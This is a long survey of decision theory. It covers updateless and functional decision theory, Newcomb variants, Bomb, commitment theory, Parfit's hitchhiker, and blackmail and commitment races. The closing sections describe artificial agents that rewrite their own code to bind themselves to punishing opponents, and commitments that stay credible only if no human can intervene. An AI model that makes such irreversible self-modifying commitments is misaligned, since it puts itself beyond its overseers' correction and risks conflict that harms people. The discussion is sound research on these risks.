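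These problems affect functional decision theory more than the general idea of acting as if one had committed. Meacham's evidential version uses only the probability of each outcome given that the agent follows a certain policy, and it also recommends leaving the $1,000. The blog post considers a similar repair and objects that it would turn functional decision theory into an updateless form of evidential decision theory, which advises against smoking in the lesion case. So someone who accepts the repair can still leave the $1,000 but can no longer claim to do better than evidential decision theory in the lesion case.

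### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz asks whether people should bind themselves now to one-boxing, in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor. He describes a case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which this backfires, even though the commitment appears to matter only in Newcomb's problem. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, with $1,000 in the transparent one, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque one only if it found that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem.

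Nobody has a reason to leave the $1,000 here, since the demon doesn't care what the agent does in this game. So everyone takes both boxes, and they receive different amounts because of what they would have done elsewhere. With accurate predictions, the payoffs are:

| Disposition in the original problem | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

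Suppose an agent will face one of these two problems, and the chance that it will be the original is q. Being disposed to take one box in the original is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), and being disposed to take both is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). The one-boxing disposition is worth more only if q is above about 50.03%, so the original problem must be at least slightly more likely than its reverse. Schwarz regards both as equally far-fetched and sees no way to tell which is more likely.

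*Functional Decision Theory* had anticipated a demon of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best in every problem and claim only that theirs does best in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A mind reader who rewards people for being two-boxers in some other problem is unfair by this standard. Schwarz replies that the cases look completely analogous, because the original predictor rewards a disposition to take one box just as the demon rewards a disposition to take two.

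The original problem differs in that an agent can qualify for the million by what it does in the problem itself, but it is doubtful that this makes it the better test. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. They mention a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of one of their own agents. The punishment depends only on how players act, yet an agent of that kind can never win, because it acts as its copy does.

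In April 2023 a commenter on Schwarz's post gave a more practical answer, which was that people constantly judge one another's characters and trust those who seem unlikely to abuse it. This resembles Newcomb's problem, because a trustworthy person gives up a small gain from cheating and receives the larger benefits of being trusted. It is hard to think of ordinary situations in which people reward someone for being likely to cheat elsewhere. If this is right, q is well above 50.03% for most people, and a one-boxing disposition is worth having. Another comment observed that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so they may have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy without a new decision theory.

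The reply is a good one, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on which predictors an agent is likely to meet. An updateless agent that expected to meet more vengeful demons than Newcomb predictors would have to take both boxes in the original problem. So an agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act won't always take one box. Its choice depends on what it believed before it learned which predictor it was facing.

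### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case against functional decision theory is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she had predicted the agent would take the right-hand box. Her chance of error is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is happy with its life and knows that it is alone in the universe, so it has no reputation to protect.

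Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. Before the prediction, a policy of choosing the right-hand box has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. Under a policy of choosing the left, the agent loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. The second policy is better unless dying in this way is worse than losing $10²⁶. An agent that valued its life at $10 million would pay far less than a trillionth of a cent to avoid such a risk. However, this calculation evaluates the policies before the prediction, while the agent chooses after seeing the bomb in the left-hand box.

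Defenders answer that of a trillion trillion agents who would choose the left, about one would find a bomb there and burn, and the rest would save $100 each. That is a good reason to want the disposition, but it doesn't help the one agent facing the bomb. Another reply is that an agent reading the note might be the simulated one, whose choice determines whether a real person later finds a bomb. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrote the case without the simulation, so this reply no longer works. In his version, choosing the safe box covers the agent's living room in glitter, which takes a few hours to clean up. He also admits that anyone who really faced something so improbable should first wonder whether they had misunderstood the situation.

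Bomb has the same structure as the transparent boxes. In both, the agent can see that one act is better but would have bound itself in advance to do the other. The only difference is that the agent gives up $1,000 in the transparent boxes and its life in Bomb. This makes it hard to accept the argument from precommitment for leaving the visible $1,000 and reject it for taking the bomb. An agent would have committed itself to the right-hand box if it thought no amount of money made up for any chance of burning to death, but an agent with those preferences could never save money by taking a slightly more dangerous road.

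### Commitment theory

In a post that was online by July 2026, Schmied offers people who find this absurd another way to describe it. He suggests that functional decision theory and its relatives belong to what he calls commitment theory, not to the theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that some commitments are worth making, so he proposes making all of them at once, through a "great commitment" always to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He thinks this commitment is, almost by definition, worth making. He leaves it to later research to find out which acts it covers, and he reads the technical work on updateless choice as an attempt to do so.

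Schmied says that someone who has made the great commitment will act like a follower of functional decision theory. They pay the driver, and in his version of Bomb they take the box with the bomb. But they don't have to believe these acts are rational. They can agree with the causal decision theorist that paying is a mistake by the usual standard, and still pay out of loyalty to their past self. Decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that is beneficial. In this respect Schmied is close to Parfit.

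The claim that the recommendations stay the same needs qualifying, because a commitment can only influence later predictions. If the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, as in Meacham's example, a causal decision theorist gains nothing by committing, whereas a follower of functional decision theory still takes one box. Schmied answers that nobody has predicted humans accurately enough before their great commitment for this to matter. That seems right about people, but an idealised agent could face such a predictor.

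It is also unclear whether an idealised agent could make the great commitment. Schmied compares it to deciding at night to get up early, which often works even when the person doesn't feel like it in the morning. He calls the commitment a psychological change and leaves open whether anyone could keep it when their life is at stake. In the terms used for earlier theories, it is a resolution rather than a binding, so MacIntosh's dilemma applies. If the agent can reconsider when it sees the bomb, it will notice that keeping the commitment now brings only death, and if it can't reconsider, it isn't choosing. Schmied's imagined agent reaches for the safe box but finds that it cannot take the box, because it could not live with betraying its past self. That agent's preferences have changed, since it now cares about loyalty as well as its own life and comfort.

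Dai objected in the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* that the proposal concedes too much. He thought it more important to settle what "rational" means than to make the recommendations easier to accept. He argued that rationality is part of any account of what one should do. Unless we had first ruled out the simpler view that we should always do what is rational, he saw no sense in conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that he meant the idea to start a conversation, and that one could also say rationality has two facets. Dai answered that he cared most about conceptual clarity, and that winning people over with a compromise could leave them more confused in the long run.

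Dai has a point, because commitment theory leaves an agent with conflicting advice at the moment of choice. Paying the driver is irrational by one standard and correct by another, and the agent needs some further reason to follow the second. But to defend his simpler view, Dai has to show that the acts in question really are rational, which its critics deny.

Schmied, too, treats commitment theory as the starting point. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, an overview of his series of posts, he says that the full theory needs metaphysical claims, which he goes on to defend. One is that the alternatives an agent has ruled out are in some sense real. If there is a reality in which the mugger's coin landed heads, paying $100 in this one goes with someone else gaining $10,000 in that one. An agent that cared equally about both realities would then maximise expected utility by paying, so its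 payment would not be an exception to expected utility. An agent that cared only about its own money in the reality where the coin landed tails would still have no reason to pay.

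## The argument that exceptions would overwhelm rational choice

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a man rescued from the desert has reached town and must decide whether to withdraw $1,000 for the driver who saved him. He cares only about his own life and money, so paying has lower expected utility than walking away. Many people think a rational agent would still pay, because committing to pay would have been worthwhile in the desert. Paying therefore seems to be an exception to the rule of maximising expected utility. A theory of rational choice could probably allow one such exception, but it is hard to see what would limit their number.

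### Two forms of the argument

The worry can be set out in steps:

1. A rational agent performs the act with the highest expected utility at the moment of choice.
2. As an exception to this rule, it keeps any commitment that was worth making, even when breaking it has higher expected utility.
3. The exception also covers commitments that the agent never made but would have done well to make.
4. For very many choices, there is some earlier situation in which it would have been worth committing to an act that does not maximise expected utility now.
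5. So the exception covers very many choices, and the rule of maximising expected utility guides almost nothing.

Without the premise about hypothetical commitments, an agent would depart from maximising only as often as it actually committed itself. But some defenders of paying want that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should pay even if it never had a chance to bind itself, and Schmied's "great commitment" covers everything it would have been good to commit to. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. One reader of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* wondered about having just committed to "always saying $9" in this game.

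How many choices are there for which some commitment would have been worth making? Suppose the ride is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker. The driver picks up people who would pay with probability r and people who would not with probability s. Committing to pay is worthwhile when

r × $999,000 > s × $1,000,000.

If r is 50%, this holds whenever s is below 49.95%, so the hitchhiker has a reason to commit even if the driver can barely read faces. Smaller favours require better judges of character. Suppose a favour is worth $12, returning it costs $10, and neighbours help half the time when they deal with people who would return it. There is then a reason to commit to returning favours only if neighbours help everyone else less than about 8% of the time. Even so, people constantly guess how others will behave, and many ordinary choices will meet the condition.

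If an exception can rest on a commitment that would have been worth making in a situation that never arose, every choice qualifies. One of Gauthier's critics imagines an eccentric who offers ten million dollars to anyone who presses a button that leaves them disposed, for four hours, to tear out a handful of hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!". Pressing the button would be worthwhile, but it would be absurd to conclude that people who never met the eccentric should tear out their hair when they hear the word. Another eccentric might have paid just as much for the opposite disposition, so if all hypothetical commitments counted, they would also contradict one another.

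The mirror argument starts from the rule of keeping commitments:

1. A rational agent keeps the commitments that were worth making.
2. As an exception to this rule, it breaks a commitment whenever breaking it has higher expected utility than keeping it.
3. An idealised agent needs a commitment only where it would otherwise do something else, because something else has higher expected utility.
4. So the exception applies in exactly the cases where the agent needed the commitment, and the commitment changes nothing.

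This conclusion is the stronger of the two. It concerns every commitment that matters, and it doesn't depend on how many hypothetical ones count.

### Where the arguments appear

The phrase "exceptions overwhelm" comes from a 2010 online discussion about a baron who threatens to expose his affair with a countess unless she pays him. One participant held that whoever commits first wins, so if the countess learns that the baron is already committed, it becomes "rational" for her to make an exception "in just this one case" and pay. The participant deliberately put "rational" in quotation marks, thinking that an agent who saw no sense in the exception had in effect already committed to refusing.

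The second participant answered that all rational decision-making has to consist of such implicit precommitments, which leaves the word with nothing special to describe. The first participant wanted to keep the word. They said an exception can be in the interest of someone who already faces the threat, even though having no such exceptions is better overall because it makes threats less likely. The second participant conceded that the concept of a specific precommitment was useful to humans but added, "For rational agents, exceptions overwhelm," without saying what rule these were exceptions to. This probably means that an idealised agent would act as if committed so often that it makes no sense to treat commitment as an addition to ordinary rational choice. That reading is close to the first argument, while the countess who pays just this once illustrates the mirror argument.

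Moral philosophers had been discussing the mirror argument since at least the 1950s, with everyone's good in place of the agent's own utility. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1955) considers W. D. Ross's objection to utilitarianism. If people should keep promises only because doing so has the best consequences, a person could defend breaking one by citing even a slight advantage. Rawls agrees that such an advantage is no defence, and writes that promising would lose its point if it were.

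In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart (1956) used similar reasoning against utilitarians who judge acts by rules and only the rules by their consequences. These utilitarians let people argue a case on its merits when two rules conflict. If one of the rules is to do whatever has the best consequences, it conflicts with the rule about keeping promises whenever keeping a promise is not for the best. People may then argue every such case on its merits, so the rule about promises no longer constrains anyone.

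Allowing reasonable excuses raises the same difficulty. In another online discussion, someone who favoured acting on the commitments one wishes one had made said they would still accept a late paper from a grieving student, because they did not wish they had committed to refusing that excuse. An objector replied that once a deadline has passed, both sides would usually prefer to avoid the penalty, so people will exploit any room for interpretation.

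### The hitchhiker at the cash machine

Four replies to these arguments give an idealised hitchhiker different advice, as two variations on the story show. In the first, he was asleep when the driver found him. The driver judged his character from his face and lifted him into the car, so the hitchhiker never promised anything. In the second, he promised to pay, but at the cash machine he learns that a free rescue party was ten minutes behind the driver. In every version, the driver tries to leave behind anyone who would not pay, whatever the reason.

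| Reply | He promised | He was asleep | He promised, but free rescue was close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best policy | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Apply Gauthier's 1994 test | Pay | Keep the money | Keep the money |
| Follow the rules of promising | Pay | Keep the money | Pay |
| Judge the act by itself | Keep the money | Keep the money | Keep the money |

Choosing the best policy means rejecting the first premise, that a rational agent maximises over acts. The agent instead maximises over policies, as in updateless choice. Paying is part of the best policy, so no exceptions remain. Someone in the 2010 discussion made this point, arguing that if a precommitment can be a whole strategy that responds to what the agent learns, there are no exceptions, only situations in which the agent has not yet decided what to do.

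This reply also stops hypothetical commitments from multiplying, because each one counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose the agent once thought it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing the driver, and a one-in-a-million chance of meeting an eccentric who pays $5,000 to people who would cheat such drivers. The policy of paying the driver has an expected gain of $999,000 ÷ 10,000 = $99.90, and the policy of cheating has an expected gain of half a cent. Absurd commitments therefore carry almost no weight, and no special rule is needed to exclude them. But the agent pays $1,000 at the cash machine even though paying can no longer gain it anything. The agent also needs an earlier set of beliefs from which to take the probabilities.

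Gauthier's 1994 test allows fewer departures from maximising. Under it, keeping a commitment is rational only if doing so leaves the agent at least as well off as if it had never committed itself. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier also considers it irrational to make a commitment that one expects to fail this test. The test conflicts with the second premise, since a commitment may have been worth making and still fail the test, and with the third, since an agent that never committed itself has nothing to keep. Gauthier also doubted the first premise. He argued against the view, which he called "natural to assume", that an agent's aim gives it reasons directly, through each act's effect on how its life goes.

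The hitchhiker who was asleep made no commitment, so there is nothing to test and he keeps the money. A driver who can tell from his face that he won't pay will leave him in the desert. The news about the rescue party also releases a hitchhiker who promised to pay, because he would have done better not to promise. If there is a 30% chance of such news, his promise is worth only $700 on average to the driver, who will refuse to take him if the trip costs $800. The test therefore limits the exceptions but gives up some of the benefits of commitment.

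### Practices and rule worship

Rawls would say that both arguments rest on a mistaken picture of what rules are. On what he calls the summary view, a rule summarizes how past cases came out when people judged each on its merits. It saves time, and anyone may set it aside in an unusual case. Rational utilitarians who calculated without error would need no such rules. But some rules define a practice, and certain acts can't exist without them. Someone can swing a bat alone in a field, but can strike out only in a game of baseball. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion, he would not have found an exception to the rule, and people would assume he was joking.

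Rawls thought that promising is a practice of this kind. Its purpose is to let people give up the freedom to decide later by what is best, so that others can plan. A promiser may still ask whether a recognised excuse applies, and extremely severe consequences of keeping the promise may be one. These excuses are part of the rule. If someone's only explanation for breaking a promise was that doing so was best on the whole, Rawls would wonder whether that person knew what promising meant.

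He also showed why a practice that allowed this kind of discretion would be hard to justify. He imagined "telishment", an institution under which officials may frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they believe society will benefit. Although a single case might seem worthwhile, the institution would leave people unsure whether any convict was guilty and whether they might be framed next.

On this reply, the premise that keeping a commitment is an exception to maximising is false in the hitchhiker's case, because maximising was never the rule for someone who has promised. Hypothetical commitments don't bind either, since nobody makes a promise merely by being in a position where it would have been wise. Nor, on this reply, is higher expected utility an accepted excuse in the mirror argument. But the reply covers only actual practices, so it doesn't extend to Newcomb's problem, where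 the agent has promised the predictor nothing.

Smart objected to this way of thinking about rules. Suppose a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, and someone has correctly worked out that this case is one of the other 1%. Smart called obeying the rule anyway "superstitious rule-worship". He compared the rule to a nautical almanack that gives a ship's true position 99% of the time, while a long calculation, done correctly, always gives it. A navigator who is in a hurry, or who makes mistakes in more than 1% of calculations, should use the almanack. Smart likewise advised people to trust ordinary moral rules where their own interests might bias them. But a navigator who has done the calculation and is sure of it would be foolish to follow the almanack. An idealised agent is always in this position, because it calculates without error.

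The comparison leaves something out. The stars don't move according to whether the navigator trusts the almanack, whereas the driver's decision depends on what the hitchhiker would do. Smart did discuss cases in which people respond to one another. Four drivers approach a crossroads, and each can stop or go on. Let m be the gain if one goes on while the rest stop, n the loss to each driver in a crash, and p the chance that a driver who usually stops will do so now. Smart calculated that it pays to go on when

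m > 3n(1 − p).

If a crash is a thousand times as bad for each driver as the gain from going on, p must exceed 99.97%. Smart thought p would rarely be so high, so most drivers would still play safe. Under the same formula, an exception becomes more attractive as other people follow the rule more reliably.

Rawls and Smart reach opposite verdicts on a secret promise to a dying man. In Smart's version, a man on a desert island promises his dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he sees that a hospital could do more good with it. Smart thought it would be rational to give the money to the hospital, though he expected that he would keep the promise himself out of habit. Rawls's reply to a similar example was that if the practice of promising allowed doing more good as an excuse, nobody could ask for or give such promises, and people often want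 to. Smart's verdict depends on the friend having misjudged the man. If the friend could have read the man's face as the driver reads the hitchhiker's, he would have looked for someone else.

But that argument doesn't show that the agent has anything left to gain once the friend is dead or the hitchhiker is in town. Rawls admitted that quoting the rules is useless against someone who questions the practice itself, as the hitchhiker can. A batter who insists on a fourth strike can't get what he wants, because he is no longer playing baseball, but a hitchhiker who breaks his promise still has $1,000. Rawls shows why the hitchhiker's excuse is not a good one within promising, but a utilitarian case for the practice gives someone who cares only about his own money no reason to comply.

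### Denying that the act is rational

Parfit holds that a disposition may be worth having even though the acts it causes are irrational. He therefore accepts the first premise and rejects the second. On this view, there are no exceptions to maximising expected utility, for commitments or anything else. If the hitchhiker has made himself someone who pays, it was rational to become such a person, but paying is a mistake. Schwarz calls this the standard position in decision theory, which accepts that an agent is sometimes better off being irrational.

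Parfit (2001) illustrated its appeal with a man whose companion keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave him. The man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and the companion can see this. In a momentary lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A principle that Gauthier once accepted implies that the man is rational to refuse, even though he knows that he will die. Gauthier later added the condition that acquiring the disposition must have made the person's life go better. Parfit could say more simply that the disposition was useful and that dying over a coconut is irrational.

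The drawback of this view is that anyone who holds it must accept the mirror argument. An idealised agent that can still choose at the cash machine will keep the money, so its commitment fails when it is needed. The agent can be rescued only if something outside its later choice, such as a commitment device, holds it to the payment, and in the desert it would gladly spend almost $999,000 on one. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to remove or penalize options may be needlessly roundabout if rational agents can simply resolve to do something and then do it. Anyone who takes Parfit's view must deny that an idealised hitchhiker can rationally do this.

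### Which earlier standpoint?

The policy reply removes the exceptions, but an agent can compare policies only from some standpoint, using the beliefs it had then. That standpoint must come before the driver looks at the hitchhiker's face, because an agent choosing its policy halfway to town, after the driver has decided, would choose to keep the money. If the only reason for picking that standpoint is that an agent there would choose to pay, the argument is circular.

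Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as requiring agents to privilege the perspective of the present. The standard theory therefore favors one standpoint too, but there is an obvious reason to favor the present, since that is when the agent acts and has the most evidence. A defender of policies needs a comparable reason for evaluating choices from an earlier standpoint.

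A reader of Schmied's post suggested using the last moment before the agent learned that it would face the problem. A participant in the 2010 discussion had said much the same about counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $100 if a coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. When asked whether it mattered if the coin had been tossed a thousand years ago, the participant answered that only the time of learning about the game mattered.

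This rule makes the answer depend on the order in which news arrives. Suppose an agent reads on Monday that the coin landed tails and hears about the game on Tuesday. It judges a policy of paying by what it knew on Monday night, when it already knew the result, so the policy was worth −$100. If it had heard about the game first, it would have judged the policy from a time when it knew neither, and paying would have been worth $4,950. The agent ends up with the same knowledge in both cases, but it refuses in the first and pays in the second.

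Going back to a standpoint with no evidence at all, as Meacham does, avoids this but may discard too much. In the discussion of Schmied's post, one commenter argued that an agent that set aside nearly everything it had learned might no longer have reason to think its own values were common in the universe, and so might give more weight to other values. Schmied answered that such an agent would not know whether the universe was large either, so keeping that belief while dropping the others would be selective. The hitchhiker's choice could change for a similar reason. If he went back to a point where he didn't know whether he would be the hitchhiker or the driver, he might count the driver's $1,000 as equal to his own.

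Social contract theories face a version of this choice. Gauthier's imagined bargainers know who they are and what advantages they have, while those in Rawls's later theory of justice do not, so the two groups would accept different terms. The difficulty is easy to miss in thought experiments because their descriptions usually supply the starting beliefs. In ordinary life, people already know a great deal when they begin making serious decisions, and nothing marks the point they should return to.

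The exact standpoint often makes no difference to the hitchhiker. He would choose to pay whether he went back an hour before the driver arrived or ten years, provided he still counted only his own life and money. The standpoint matters more when the agent's evidence has ruled out the outcome that would have rewarded its policy. Suppose two idealised agents now know that the coin landed tails, but before they had any evidence one thought heads 50% likely and the other 0.5%. A policy of paying was worth $4,950 by the first agent's original odds and 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50 by the second's. The first therefore hands over $100 and the second refuses, although they want the same thing and agree about every relevant fact. Maximising expected utility on their present beliefs would lead both to keep the money.

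## Refusing blackmail when both sides can commit

Blackmail complicates updateless choice because the agent's initial beliefs must account for someone else who can also choose a policy. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who wants nothing from the agent, a blackmailer wants money. If a victim gains by committing to refuse, a blackmailer may gain by committing to threaten her anyway.

### A blackmailer who only predicts

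Suppose a blackmailer holds a letter whose release would cost the victim $1,000, and he demands $100 to keep it private. He makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay, and he releases the letter if she refuses. His predictions are right with probability p, whatever her policy is.

A victim whose policy is to pay receives a threat whenever he predicts her correctly, so the policy costs her 100p on average. A victim whose policy is to refuse receives a threat only when he mistakes her for someone who pays. She then loses $1,000, so her policy costs 1,000(1 − p) on average. Refusing is the better policy when

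1,000(1 − p) < 100p, or p > 10/11, which is about 90.9%.

| Accuracy of the predictions | Average cost of a policy of paying | Average cost of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 | $200 |
| 90% | $90 | $100 |
| 95% | $95 | $50 |
| 99% | $99 | $10 |

One-boxing was worthwhile even if the predictor was only slightly better than a coin toss. Refusing blackmail requires a much more accurate predictor, because each mistaken threat costs a refuser ten times what the blackmailer asked for. If the demand is d and the harm from release is h, the predictor's accuracy p must exceed h/(h + d). A policy of refusing small demands is therefore harder to justify than one of refusing large demands. A demand for $500 lowers the threshold to 67%, while a demand for $10 raises it to 99%.

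Once the victim has received a threat that the blackmailer will carry out, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs her $1,000. The prediction is in the past and she already knows what it was, so paying maximises expected utility under both causal and evidential decision theory. If she refuses, she makes an exception to maximising expected utility and loses $900 more than if she had paid.

A victim who could bind herself before the prediction would therefore do so, and if the prediction is 99% accurate, she would pay up to $89 to be able to. A policy she can revise is less useful. Pruss (2015) observed that an agent would do well to adopt a policy of refusing blackmailers, but would do better to drop it once someone blackmails the agent. A blackmailer who foresees this will threaten the agent after all. An updateless victim keeps refusing, provided her original beliefs put p above 10/11.

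### A blackmailer who commits as well

Now suppose the blackmailer can commit to threatening the victim regardless of her policy, and to releasing the letter if she refuses. Releasing it costs him $50 in legal risk. The accuracy of his predictions no longer matters, because he doesn't act on them.

| | Victim's policy is to pay | Victim's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens her | She loses $100, he gains $100 | She loses $1,000, he loses $50 |
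| He leaves her alone | Neither gains or loses | Neither gains or loses |

If the blackmailer learns, before committing himself, that his target has bound herself to refuse, he does best to leave her alone. If he has already bound himself to threaten her and she learns this before she commits, she does best to pay. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, they get the worst result for both. Committing earlier therefore helps only if the other party learns of it before committing. A commitment made at noon has no influence on someone who commits at one o'clock and hears of it only afterwards.

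*The Blackmail Equation*, an online post about the baron who blackmails a countess, argues that the cost of carrying out the threat is irrelevant if the baron can credibly commit. The countess will pay, so he will never have to do it. He could even add that he will burn down his own palace. This holds only if the countess is certain to give in. If a share v of victims would pay a committed blackmailer, the one in the table can expect to gain

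100v − 50(1 − v),

which is positive only if v is above one third. If releasing the letter cost him $5,000, more than 98% of victims would have to pay.

The victim faces a similar calculation. Suppose that a share k of blackmailers have committed to making their threats whatever she would do, and that the rest predict her response perfectly. A policy of paying costs her $100 in every case. A policy of refusing costs her $1,000 with probability k, so refusing is better if k is below 10%.

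Each threshold depends on how the other side tends to act. If most victims refuse, blackmailers lose by committing, so few do, refusing is safe, and expected utility favours it. If most victims pay, committed blackmailers are common, a lone refuser does badly, and expected utility favours paying. The description of the game doesn't determine which population the victim lives in.

### Countering a commitment to refuse

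Participants in an online discussion debated whether a blackmailer can counter a commitment to refuse. The person who raised the question imagined a world where hypnotic suggestions are unbreakable. A newly elected mayor with many secrets broadcasts a hypnotist making her unable to give in to blackmail, and would-be blackmailers give up. Soon every new mayor does the same. Then, on election night, a crime boss sends the next mayor a video of a hypnotist making him certain to blackmail her even if she can't give in. If she still has herself hypnotized, she only guarantees that her secrets will come out.

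One participant suggested that anyone who might become mayor could commit years earlier never to open a video from a crime boss. But the boss could commit to ignoring that commitment, and there is no obvious point at which this exchange of commitments would end.

Another participant rewrote the story as two short computer programs that each output 0 or 1. If one program has a fixed output and the other responds to it, the outcome favors the fixed program. If each program runs the other to find its output, neither finishes. "Blackmail" and "refuse" are only labels for these outputs. The participant concluded that no purely abstract argument could show either that victims can always protect themselves or that they never can.

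This seems right, but the payoffs aren't symmetrical. When both parties in the table stand firm, the victim loses $900 more than if she had given in, while the blackmailer loses only $50 more than if he had left her alone, so he has less to lose by being stubborn. The program example also shows why flawless reasoning doesn't settle the matter. An idealised agent can calculate its best response to any fixed policy, but if each party waits to see the other's policy before choosing its own, neither has a fixed policy to respond to.

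A blackmailer might also try to get around a commitment by avoiding knowledge of it. In another discussion, someone asked whether the blackmailer could hide that he had heard of it, or erase it from his memory. The reply was that the victim should refuse in these cases too, so that the blackmailer gains nothing from ignorance. This deters a blackmailer who chooses ignorance because he expects to gain from it, but one who never considered her policy will still release the letter when she refuses.

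### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that the advantage of committing first can lead agents to commit much too early. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, such as whether someone created their present options by acting maliciously. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating and usually give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation often restrains them. For example, such an agent won't hand over its lunch money if it expects this to invite much more bullying. But reputation may not be enough if the stakes are very high.

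In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. An agent that gives way to every commitment it learns about therefore has a reason to make its own before it learns of any. Thinking longer can also be a disadvantage, because if the agent works out what others have probably committed to, it will give way to them. It is therefore under pressure to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo notes that such agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but that each benefits from committing sooner.

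In his example of a disaster, two artificial general intelligences each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable ideas of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could have used. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky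 solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 units, so each sees the other as a bully.

One objection is that agents this capable would see the danger coming. Kokotajlo replied that they face the pressure to commit early on, before they are wise enough to see the danger. He also thought software could bind itself more easily than people can, because it would only have to change its code. He wasn't certain the problem was a big one, but he recalled that he had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

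*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that the means of making promises trustworthy may make threats credible. For example, ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. The paper adds that some commitments by AI agents may be credible only if no human can intervene, which makes a mistaken commitment harder to correct.

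### Refusing to reward the first mover

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. His example was the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player has committed to demanding $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then average slightly less than $5, and so gain nothing by demanding more. Committing earlier wouldn't help, because his response doesn't depend on who committed first.

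| Demand | Chance of agreeing (just under) | Average for the player who demands | Average for the player who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always agrees | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The same method works against blackmail. The blackmailer in the table above gains $100 if the victim pays and loses $50 if she refuses. If she pays slightly less than a third of the time, he loses on average by threatening her, so a blackmailer who can predict this will leave her alone. If she meets one who has committed to threatening her whatever her policy is, she loses about $700 on average, compared with $1,000 if she always refused. If all other blackmailers predict her policy perfectly, it is better than always paying as long as fewer than about 14% of blackmailers have committed in this way.

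The method can also make a disagreement about what is fair less damaging. B thinks that A deserves 50 units, so B could accept A's demand for 67 just under three quarters of the time. They would then fail to agree about a quarter of the time instead of every time.

Kokotajlo largely accepted the reply. He said that agents who reason like this don't count as consequentialists in his narrow sense, and he agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well. He worried that people might build AI systems that wouldn't. Dai was less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

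Another participant objected that the method deters only opponents who respond to it. Someone who fears losing bargaining power may have committed to an unfair demand for the same reason Yudkowsky commits to resisting one. Kokotajlo answered that someone who never gives in can't be exploited, since exploitation means the exploiter gains, but he conceded that they can still be badly hurt. He was hopeful overall, because an agent that expects to meet many others with defences against exploitation has little reason to commit to bullying them. In the blackmail example, such an agent would expect v to be below one third.

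### Bargaining power and learning

Some people had hoped that highly intelligent agents would avoid these problems by being updateless. In 2024 a researcher who had worked on the question with Abram Demski, a specialist in updateless choice, argued that this was unlikely. A driver in Chicken could watch the other car and swerve whenever the other driver doesn't. This prevents every crash, but an opponent who knows about the policy will never swerve. A driver who ignores the other car can't be manipulated this way, but will crash into anyone equally stubborn. An agent whose acts depend more on what it learns about others can respond to them better, but they can also influence it more easily.

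The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, others can still use the information to influence the agent. If it doesn't, the agent must rely on its earlier beliefs, which may be poor. Two updateless agents that initially believe most opponents back down will both commit to standing firm. Demski described such a meeting as a race to make the least informed decision.

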